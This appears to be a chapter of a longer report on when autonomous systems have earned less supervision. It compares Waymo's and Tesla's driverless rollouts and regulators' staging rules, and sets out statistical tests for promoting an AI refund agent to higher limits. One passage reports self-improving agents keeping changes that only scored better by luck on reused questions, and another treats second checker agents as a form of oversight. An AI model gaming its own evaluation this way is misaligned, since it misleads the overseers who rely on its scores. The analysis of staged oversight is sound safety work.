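When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, its cars had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of those miles, fewer than one in 250, without an operator. Waymo therefore had to predict how the cars would behave alone mostly from trips on which an operator could intervene.

Suppose a cyclist swerves and the operator brakes. The car's log records the braking but not what the software would have done. Waymo's engineers replay the scene in a simulator from the moment the operator took over, with the software still driving. They use a model of human behaviour to predict how the cyclist would have reacted. If the simulated car hits the cyclist, they estimate how bad the injury would be. They calculate a crash rate at each level of severity from many such replays and compare it with the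 rate for human drivers in similar conditions.

The result depends heavily on the model of the cyclist. If the simulated cyclist gets out of the way more readily than a real one would, the software will look safer than it is. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that predicting pedestrians and cyclists adds uncertainty. This is easier for the refund shop, because a draft that an employee rejects already contains the payment the agent would have made.

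Waymo also tests the software on emergencies that its cars may never have encountered. Before driverless operation in a new operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the car is designed to drive itself), engineers run the proposed software through simulated conflicts that could occur there. They score each conflict for collisions and serious injuries and check whether the totals meet the targets, as *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains. One benchmark is a model of a sober, attentive driver, a stricter standard than the average driver.

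### Waymo's readiness reviews

Waymo holds a readiness review before it uses new software, makes a major hardware change, significantly expands its operating conditions or removes the operator. Webb and colleagues say that the review is most detailed for removing the operator, and that driverless service then starts in a small area with few trips. If a review finds a critical problem, Waymo delays the change.

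*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that these reviews now use, and Waymo still refers readers to it in its safety posts. Three criteria concern crashes: simulated conflicts, the predicted crash rate, and the situations most likely to cause severe injury. Another three cover traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and stopping where the car shouldn't. Stopping is not always the safe choice, because a driverless car that gets stuck has nobody to move it. The other six cover the company's own work, such as whether it has analysed hazards, dealt with known bugs and prepared to monitor the cars after launch.

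Each method's owner writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior managers reads the reports and makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board, a group of executives, decides whether to approve the release. The board also sets the fleet's maximum mileage and decides how to divide that mileage between cities, how quickly to roll out the release, and which new conditions to include, such as denser fog.

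The mileage limit is worth copying. The refund shop could add a cap of 2,000 refunds a week to its $50 limit and hold another review before allowing more.

Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower the bar after a disappointing result. But it doesn't publish the full set of targets, so outsiders can't check whether a release met them. The board also has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion outranks the others, although a single event has sometimes blocked a release. The board therefore has to use its judgement, which may be too optimistic. A separate team of safety experts documents and challenges the process, but that team is also part of Waymo.

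### Streets first, then freeways, then not freeways

Waymo treated freeways as a separate permission and began driverless service on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). It stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July.

In November, three Waymos entered a closed construction area near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the earlier ones. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused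 no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

Waymo had more driverless experience than any other US company, but most of it evidently did not help with a closed freeway lane. Its other permissions kept growing. After the freeway withdrawal, Waymo let passengers as young as 13 travel alone in eight cities, according to FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*. This is sensible if the two decisions rest on separate evidence, since the car's inability to handle a freeway doesn't endanger a teenager on a city street.

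### Tesla's faster route

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. A monitor sat in the front passenger seat, and most of the early passengers were influencers and selected customers. Tesla tested cars without a monitor in December. On 22 January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced on X that passengers were now riding without one. Only a few cars had no monitor at first, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*.

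Passengers and observers reported that a second Tesla followed some of those first cars. A man who filmed one such pair guessed that Tesla was using the second car "for validation". BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* mentions claims that the monitors had moved into the car behind and might be able to intervene from there, but adds that nobody had officially confirmed the second car's purpose.

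If staff in the trailing car could stop the robotaxi, Tesla was still supervising the rides, and a clean record from them would be weaker evidence of how the car performs on its own. If the staff could only watch, the trailing car was an inexpensive way to collect evidence about driverless operation, and other companies might do well to copy it.

By August, Tesla seems to have removed the monitors from its Austin robotaxis. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that a crowdsourced tracker had logged 170 recent rides there in 54 different cars, none with a monitor. The data came from volunteers, not Tesla, so they may have missed some cars.

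On 3 September, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver could not take over. The Cybercab reached Dallas on 19 November, and Tesla was extending its hours towards round-the-clock service, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

Tesla's fleet grew even faster than its list of cities. In late May 2026, the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 42 Teslas. By 10 November it listed 1,302, five more than Waymo had, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Registered cars are not necessarily on the road, so the register is a poor measure of how much either company drives. But it suggests how quickly a company can increase exposure once it no longer needs an employee in each car.

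### What Tesla has published

Tesla has publicly justified these steps mostly with totals and assurances. Musk's announcement in January was a short post congratulating his engineers. In the following months, Tesla executives told investors that the driverless service in Texas had had no accidents or injuries, according to *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report. Tesla also reported 380,000 miles without a monitor in late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

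Neither kind of figure shows why Tesla thought the cars were ready in January, because both date from after the decision. An outsider would need to know what Tesla had required of the cars beforehand, how often monitors had stepped in, and what would have happened if they hadn't. Waymo doesn't publish all of this either, but its papers describe the questions it asks and who answers them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal safety regulator, has asked Tesla how it determined that the Cybercab meets each safety standard, including one that requires a foot-operated brake. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that Tesla asked the agency to keep the entire answer confidential. The public can read only a 30-page guide for emergency crews. NHTSA has not said that the car breaks any standard. Zoox, whose robotaxi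 also has no steering wheel, got an exemption that limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year, while Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab meets the standards.

Passengers have complained about long waits, wrong drop-off points and doors that don't close properly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. These complaints are mostly about service, although dropping a passenger on the wrong side of a busy road could also be a safety problem. Tesla says it puts safety first and expands in phases. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors in October that nothing fundamental limited the Cybercab to Austin (Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises As Cybercabs Overtake Model Ys*).

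Tesla was much further behind in California. It said in its report for the last quarter of 2025 that its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still needed safety drivers. Asianet Newsable's list of places where Tesla ran robotaxis in late October 2026 includes three Texas cities and parts of Florida, but nowhere in California.

### California's three stages

The difference between Tesla's services in the two states is probably due more to regulation than to road conditions. California requires companies to test with a safety driver, then test without one, before they can apply to deploy the cars commercially.

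The DMV revised these rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles, which the old rules did not allow. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV also gained powers to restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive. Some provisions take effect later than others.

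A fleet of 100 cars could complete the 50,000-mile minimum by driving 500 miles each, perhaps within a week. The minimum stops a company from skipping a stage, but meeting it is little evidence that the company is ready for the next one. The safety case will therefore probably be the more demanding requirement, though that depends on how critically the DMV reads it.

The robotaxi that Uber is developing with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro is now going through these stages. The companies began testing with a driver in December 2025, got a permit to test without one in May 2026 and have since begun doing so. Employees will ride next, and the companies plan to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026).

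A robotaxi service also needs approval from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California in August 2026, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). The DMV had approved the same areas on 21 November 2025, as a letter attached to Waymo's filing confirms. A second regulator can catch problems the first one missed, but in this case its approval came almost nine months later.

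### Texas, Nevada and Beijing

Texas leaves most of these decisions to the company. An operator needs the state's authorisation, and anyone can look up how many vehicles an operator has registered. But Texas sets no minimum test mileage and does not require a period with a safety driver. Tesla could therefore remove its safety monitors when it judged the cars ready.

The argument for this approach is that any fixed mileage requirement is arbitrary, and a company with good evidence should not have to wait until it reaches one. That is reasonable if someone outside the company can see the evidence, but in Texas the public mostly sees the number of cars.

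Nevada limits the number of cars in advance. In August 2026 it allowed Tesla up to 5,000 driverless cars in the first 12 months of its permit, and Waymo up to 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Tesla got the larger allowance despite having far less driverless experience. It had asked for 5,000, so the limit may not restrain it much.

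Chinese cities have moved the safety operator out of the car more gradually, most clearly in Beijing. In April 2022, the city's pilot zone let Baidu and Pony.ai carry passengers with the operator in the front passenger seat instead of at the wheel. It then allowed tests with the operator in the back. In March 2023, it gave both companies permits to run cars with nobody on board while staff watched remotely.

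An operator in the passenger seat can still see the road and stop the car, but one in the back adds little protection in an emergency. The back-seat stage mainly lets the regulator and the company see how the car performs when nobody in front can help, while someone is still there to calm a passenger or deal with the police. The refund shop could similarly let its agent pay refunds without approval for a month while an employee watches the payments go out and can cancel them.

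### Who is still watching an empty car

Removing the person from the driver's seat is the most visible step, but Waymo and Tesla have both changed several other things, often at different times.

| What changes | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the car | Operator at the wheel, then nobody | Monitor in the passenger seat, then nobody |
| Area | Phoenix, then other cities; freeways added late and withdrawn | Part of Austin, then other Texas cities and parts of Florida |
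| Hours | Round the clock in Phoenix and San Francisco by early 2023 | Moving towards round the clock in late 2026 |
| Passengers | Employees or selected users, then anyone; teenagers alone in eight cities | Influencers and selected customers, then the public |
| Staff outside the car | Remote assistants who cannot steer | Trailing cars at first, purpose unconfirmed; remote drivers |

Staff outside the car can have different powers. Waymo's cars contact a remote assistant when they meet something unexpected, such as a closed road. The assistant can explain the scene or tell the car to pull over, but cannot steer it. On-call engineers can also take all or part of the fleet off the road at any hour. Bonk, writing about Tesla, mentions remote drivers, who can control the car from a distance. Webb and colleagues do not count a trip as driverless if a remote human is expected to do any of the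 driving. Other companies may count differently, so totals of "driverless" miles are not always comparable between companies.

Remote staff also can't do much in a sudden emergency. A car going 30 miles per hour travels 220 feet in the five seconds an assistant might need to look at the screen and understand the problem. That delay is acceptable when a car is stuck behind a delivery van, but too long when a child runs into the road. Waymo says its cars do not rely on remote help for anything urgent or critical to safety. California now sets training and licensing standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants, and requires companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

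Remote supervision per car can fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. Suppose a company has 20 assistants looking after 200 cars. If the fleet grows to 1,000 cars and the company hires no more assistants, each one will look after 50 cars instead of 10. People may not notice on an ordinary day, because few cars need help at once. But Waymo's cars have shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, and many cars could need help at the same time in an event like that.

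## How long a clean record justifies a promotion?

A company has to decide how much good performance is enough before it takes the safety driver out of a car, as does the refund shop before it lets its agent pay $500 alone. A short clean record is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. AWS scores an agent on its last 50 actions, but an agent that gets 5% of its refunds wrong still has about an 8% chance of handling 50 in a row correctly.

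### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

Suppose the agent gets each refund wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting *n* refunds right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 refunds and just under 5% for 299. A clean record would therefore be unremarkable for such an agent after 100 refunds but fairly surprising after 299.

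The zero-failure bound is the failure rate at which a clean record of a given length would have exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Refunds, all correct | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For longer records, *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule gives 6% for 50 refunds, which is close enough, and 25% for 12, which is a little high. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

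*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being good enough. Suppose the shop tries 100 agents, of which 99 fail on 1% of refunds and one never fails. About five of the 99 will get through 299 refunds without a mistake, so most of the agents that pass will be bad.

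The requirement is also difficult for good agents to meet. An agent that fails only 0.5% of the time, half the rate the shop wants to rule out, has a 22% chance of completing 299 refunds without a mistake. The shop could allow one mistake, but it would then need 473 refunds to make the same claim. It would have to choose between these tests before seeing the agent's results.

### Wald's sequential test

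The sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this choice. It weighs the evidence after every observation and stops when the evidence is strong enough to decide either way. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, adapts the test to check whether a change has made an agent worse. The test works equally well for deciding promotions.

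The shop first has to define good and bad agents. Suppose a good agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong and a bad one gets 2% wrong, and the shop accepts a 5% chance of promoting a bad agent and a 10% chance of holding back a good one.

The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the agent's record if the agent is bad divided by its probability if the agent is good. The ratio starts at 1. A correct refund lowers the ratio only slightly, multiplying it by 0.98 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.985, because bad agents also get most refunds right. A mistake multiplies it by 0.02 ÷ 0.005, or 4. The shop promotes the agent when the ratio falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or one in 18, and refuses the promotion when the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5.

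| Mistakes so far | Correct refunds needed for promotion | When the latest mistake means refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 191 | – |
| 1 | 282 | Never |
| 2 | 373 | Within the first 36 refunds |
| 3 | 465 | Within the first 128 refunds |

An agent with a clean record therefore earns promotion after 191 refunds, and each mistake means it needs about 91 more correct refunds. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 290 refunds on average for a good agent and 155 for a bad one. The true averages are somewhat higher, because one mistake can push the ratio well past the limit. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 460 refunds for either agent.

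The 191 refunds support a weaker claim than the 299 in the first table. The sequential test was designed to distinguish a 0.5% failure rate from a 2% one, and an agent that fails 1% of the time has roughly an even chance of promotion. If the shop would regret promoting that agent, it should set "bad" at 1% and accept a longer test.

Bhardwaj also recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too little evidence. If an agent passes 45 of 50 runs and the required true pass rate is 85%, the result is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96%. The same 90% pass rate over 200 runs would be enough to show that the agent meets the requirement.

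### Why daily checks spoil an ordinary test

A manager who wants 299 clean refunds will probably keep a running count rather than choose a batch in advance and wait for the result. If the agent makes a mistake on refund 180, the manager will restart the count from zero, which gives the agent another chance. An agent that fails 1% of the time will reach 299 in a row after about 1,900 refunds on average, which is less than three weeks at 100 refunds a day. Even one that fails 2% of the time will reach 299 after about seven months on average.

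Ordinary significance tests also produce more false positives when someone checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first favourable one. A test with a 5% chance of a false positive has about a 14% chance with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) says that, for deployed systems in general, p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when people can stop collecting data at any time.

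Anytime-valid tests keep their guarantee however often people check the results. They are easiest to understand as a betting game. The shop starts with an imaginary dollar and repeatedly bets that the next refund will be correct. It sets the odds so that the game is fair if the agent fails 2% of the time. A correct refund multiplies the money by 0.995 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.015, and a mistake divides it by four. These multipliers are the reciprocals of Wald's. If the agent fails 2% of the time or more, the shop can't expect to make money, and its chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20.

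The shop therefore promotes the agent when the imaginary dollar reaches $20, which takes 198 refunds if there are no mistakes. That is seven more than Wald's test requires, but the shop can now pause, continue or stop for any reason. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the general rule that stopping when the money reaches 1 ÷ α keeps the chance of a false positive below α.

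*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applied such a test to agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions. These agents usually keep any change that raises their score on a small set of questions. If they test hundreds of changes on the same questions, many of the ones they keep were just lucky. PACE gives the old and new versions the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question, the imaginary money grows by half if the new version wins and shrinks by half if the old one does. The agent adopts the change when the money reaches $20, so eight straight wins are enough.

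ZayxShawn compared PACE with the usual rule on small language models that solved school mathematics and science questions. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them did not help on fresh questions. PACE adopted almost none. However, its caution also limited its gains. In a run where a modest real improvement was available, PACE raised accuracy by 14 percentage points and the usual rule by 18.

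The guarantee in PACE covers each proposed change separately, so an agent that proposes 100 useless changes may still adopt up to five of them on average. The shop has the same problem if it replaces its agent every month and gives each new version the same test. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 passes is slightly over 50%.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) solves this by making each test stricter than the one before. It divides a total allowance for error among all future versions, giving version *r* a share proportional to 1 ÷ *r*². With a total allowance of 5%, the shop's first version would need 348 clean refunds to show a failure rate below 1%, and its tenth would need 806. The extra testing is fairly modest for a guarantee that covers every later version, although the guarantee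 depends on the shop testing each one on new cases.

### Taking earlier evidence into account

For a given record, the zero-failure bound is the same whether the agent first passed months of simulation or had no earlier testing. Bayesian inference can include the earlier evidence in a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then update the prior with the record. But few people could justify a complete prior, and when the record has no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior.

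Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini of City, University of London, and his colleagues have developed, needs much less prior information. The shop states only what it can defend, for example that it is 90% sure the agent gets at most one refund in 10,000 wrong. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proved that this worst prior puts all its weight on just two failure rates. For a clean record, one is the goal that the shop hopes the agent has met, and the other is just above the limit that the shop wants to rule out. If the goal is ε, the shop's prior confidence in it is θ, and the limit is *p*, then after *n* clean refunds the shop's confidence that the agent is below the limit is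 at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence in a failure rate below 0.1%, and the goal is 0.01%.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the goal | Clean refunds needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Zero-failure bound, no prior | 2,995 |

Strong earlier evidence can cut the shop's work by almost three-quarters, but weak earlier evidence makes the method stricter than the ordinary bound. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars, where the requirements are tens or hundreds of millions of miles.

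The method's weak point is the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on what share of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to meet the goal. That makes sense for a nuclear plant's shutdown system, but AI agents have hardly any such history. A shop that was already 95% sure its agent met the goal would need no clean refunds before promoting it, so a supplier has a reason to encourage high confidence. Someone with nothing to gain from the promotion should set the figure.

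The shop also can't reuse one pessimistic-looking prior for every decision. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that whether a prior is conservative depends on the evidence and the claim. Under the assumptions in the table, no record, however long, can support a claim stricter than the 0.01% goal.

### How a little use can justify more

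A small doubt about a system can account for nearly all of its risk. Strigini (2025) gives an example in workshop slides. If people are 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million uses, but there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 100, the overall risk per use is about one in 1,000. Almost all of that comes from the 10% chance. But a system that failed once in 100 uses would probably fail early, so 300 clean uses reduce the overall risk to about one in 18,000.

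*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a rule for expanding use. The rule limits how much further a fleet of self-driving cars can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen level, and each stretch of safe driving justifies a longer one. This avoids having to prove at the start that the fleet has a tiny accident rate, which would take far too long.

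Bishop and colleagues start with the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. They make the worst possible assumption about how often it fails if it does have one. The future use they can support is then a fixed multiple, *k*, of past use.

| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Required confidence in no accident | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 90% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 3 |
| 82% | 95% | 1 |
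| 92% | 95% | 5 |
| 95% | 95% | 100 |

In the last row, experience needs to add little confidence because the prior confidence is already almost as high as required. Bishop and colleagues write that their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air".

In an example with *k* = 3, one test car drives for a month without an accident, which justifies three cars for the next month and then nine for the month after. By then the fleet has completed 13 car-months. That record supports another 39 car-months, or a little over four months if the fleet stays at nine cars.

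Suppose the shop applies the same multiple to one kind of serious mistake, paying the wrong person. If its agent handles 100 refunds a day for ten days without making this mistake, those 1,000 refunds justify another 3,000. These would take 30 days at the current rate, or ten days at 300 a day. If the shop opened the agent to all customers, with 10,000 refunds a day, it would reach 3,000 in about seven hours.

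If the shop instead reviews the record every week, it could allow 100 refunds a day in the first week, 300 in the second, 1,200 in the third, 4,800 in the fourth and all 10,000 in the fifth. This schedule is quick, but it depends on several assumptions, and the shop may not be able to defend them all.

The biggest assumption is the 80% confidence that there is no fault. Bishop and colleagues think this kind of confidence is plausible for simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes when it detects an obstacle, but generally not for complex ones that rely on machine learning. The shop might be that confident in the gateway that blocks payments above the limit, but it could hardly be that confident in the language model that reads the complaints.

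For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing "no fault" with "a very low failure rate". This substitution works only while expected failures are negligible. If the agent pays the wrong person once in a million refunds, the risk of a wrong payment over 3,000 refunds is 0.3%, which the shop can ignore. Over a week at full volume, the risk is about 7%, most of the 10% the shop was willing to accept. So the shop would need better evidence from other sources as it expanded the agent's use.

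The required confidence also applies to each step separately, so a shop that accepts a 10% risk at each step may face a total risk of up to 20%, which is the doubt it started with. A single wrong payment proves that there is a fault, so the shop can no longer use the argument and needs another basis for continuing. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in early use, when an accident would be a serious warning, but say that their method is inadequate later, when even an acceptably safe fleet will have some accidents.

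### Ten times the money, ten times the record

The shop can choose an acceptable failure rate by fixing the expected loss per refund, which is the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure. If each mistake costs the full $50 limit, a 1% failure rate costs the shop an average of 50 cents per refund. To keep that average at a $500 limit, the shop needs a failure rate of 0.1%, which raises the required record from 299 clean refunds to 2,995.

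By the rule of three, if a failure costs *L* and the shop can tolerate an expected loss of *e* per action, the agent needs about 3*L* ÷ *e* clean actions. At 100 refunds a day and a tolerance of $0.50 per refund, that takes three days for a $50 limit, a month for $500 and most of a year for $5,000.

These times count only claims of the relevant size, and large claims are less common than small ones. Evidence about refunds between $50 and $500 has to come from the agent's drafts of such refunds, which employees still check. If only five of these claims arrive each day, collecting 2,995 will take about 20 months. Raising the limit to just $100 would require only 598 clean refunds under the same rule. The shop could also reduce the loss from mistakes, for example by holding large payments for a day. If that halved the loss, the shop would need half as many clean refunds.

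The expected-loss formula can be too strict or too lenient. Many refunds are far below the limit, so the formula overstates what an average mistake costs. But a shop that could survive a hundred $500 losses but not one $50,000 loss should be stricter about $50,000 refunds than the formula requires. The formula also measures loss per refund. If the shop wants to keep its daily loss constant while expanding from 100 refunds a day to 10,000, it needs a failure rate a hundred times lower, even if the limit stays the same.

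### What every count takes for granted

All of these calculations assume that the agent in the record is the one the shop is about to promote. Sun and colleagues cite a case in which researchers replaced the Claude model in an agent that tests scientific hypotheses with a smaller Claude model, and the agent's false-positive rate on one benchmark rose from 8% to 78%. Bishop and colleagues would let the old record count after a change if the developer could convincingly show that the change had not made the system less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later work on the mathematics for changes that people believe are improvements, though with a language model that belief would itself need testing.

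Future cases must also resemble past ones. If gift cards make up 5% of claims, about 15 of the 299 clean refunds involve them. Those 15 are compatible with a failure rate of 18% on gift card claims. Bishop and colleagues similarly warn against using a summer's driving to predict how a car will perform in winter.

Independence is harder to check. Suppose the 299 refunds came from ten delayed shipments, with about 30 nearly identical claims from each. An agent that handles one claim correctly will probably handle the others from that shipment correctly too, so the record is closer to ten trials than 299. Ten clean trials rule out only failure rates above 26%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to correlated tests like these.

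A second agent that checks the first may add less evidence than the shop expects. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this overlap, but using one from a different company made no further significant difference. A shop that wants a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes should at least run the two on different models.

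Finally, the shop can count only the mistakes it notices. If employees and customers catch one mistake in five, the true failure rate could still be about 5% after 299 refunds with no known mistake.

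## What do autonomous miles and disengagement counts prove?

Robotaxi companies often cite how many miles their cars have driven, or how rarely a safety driver had to take over. A few million driverless miles can show whether a car is in fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but it takes far more miles to show whether it is in fewer fatal ones. Takeover counts prove much less, because they depend on the safety driver as well as the car.

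### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure bound to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

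That is the easier case because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths, and the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish before release how often the cars will kill people. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any would be enough to test for those.

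RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many driverless cars are on the road. This is a reason to expand in stages, since the public has to bear some of the risk before anyone can measure it.

In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini defends the calculation, but only for cases where the miles are the only evidence. Earlier evidence can change the answer, as it can with refunds. Under Zhao and colleagues' conservative Bayesian method, someone who is already 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, while someone who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

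### The deaths in Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), so it probably passed 275 million in July. But people have died in crashes involving its cars, so the formula, which requires a failure-free record, does not apply.

There have been at least three such crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars. Shaban, of NBC Bay Area, describes it as the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company. Another car then struck and killed the rider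 and drove off (Boing Boing, 2025). The third crash, in Dallas, happened after the June count ended (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*).

The human death rate includes people killed when another driver hit them at a red light, so a fair comparison has to count such deaths for both Waymo and human drivers or for neither, even though none of the three reports blames the Waymo. With two deaths up to June, the same claim would take about 578 million miles. This is slightly unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once over the miles of all vehicles, including the others in the crash. Waymo said in the March 2026 edition of its safety data that it had driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

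The miles also come from many versions of the software. Zhao and colleagues show how many extra miles a change can require. Suppose a car has just completed the 69 million miles without a death that it needed to support a safety claim. If its developer is 99% sure that a new version is no more dangerous, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. If the developer is only 80% sure, the new version needs about 170 million more. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

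### What California's 50,000 miles can show

California's minimum for each testing phase is much smaller, at 50,000 miles for light vehicles. If a company's vehicles complete those miles without a crash, the rule of three shows only that their crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), calculated crash rates for human drivers in four urban areas where Waymo operates. Away from freeways, they had about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles and about four police-reported crashes of any kind. The bound of 60 is 40 times the human injury-crash rate.

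A car ten times as likely as a human driver to be in an injury crash would still have a 47% chance of completing the state's 50,000-mile minimum without one. A company would need about two million miles without an injury crash to show that its cars' injury-crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers. The state's minimum can expose common faults, such as a car that stops dead at every flashing light, but it isn't enough by itself to show that a car is safe.

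### Why supervised miles count for less

Miles with a safety driver are weaker evidence because they measure the car and the driver together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software alone would have ten injury crashes per million miles, and that the safety driver prevents 95% of them. The recorded rate would be 0.5 per million, about a third of the rate for human drivers, even though the software's rate on its own would be nearly seven times theirs.

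Learning anything about the software from such a record requires looking at what the driver prevented. Testing rules therefore required companies to report disengagements, and California made the reports public. In some disengagements, the car detects a fault or a danger and hands over control. In others, the driver takes over because they see a problem that the car has missed, or think there is one.

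A cautious safety driver makes the software's disengagement score worse. Suppose two drivers each supervise the same software for 100,000 miles, and each meets ten dangerous situations that the software can't handle.

| | Cautious driver | Relaxed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations in which the driver takes over | 10 | 6 |
| Dangerous situations that end well by luck | 0 | 4 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 40 | 0 |
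| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 16,667 |

The relaxed driver's score is eight times better, and the test was more dangerous. The refund shop's correction rate has the same flaw.

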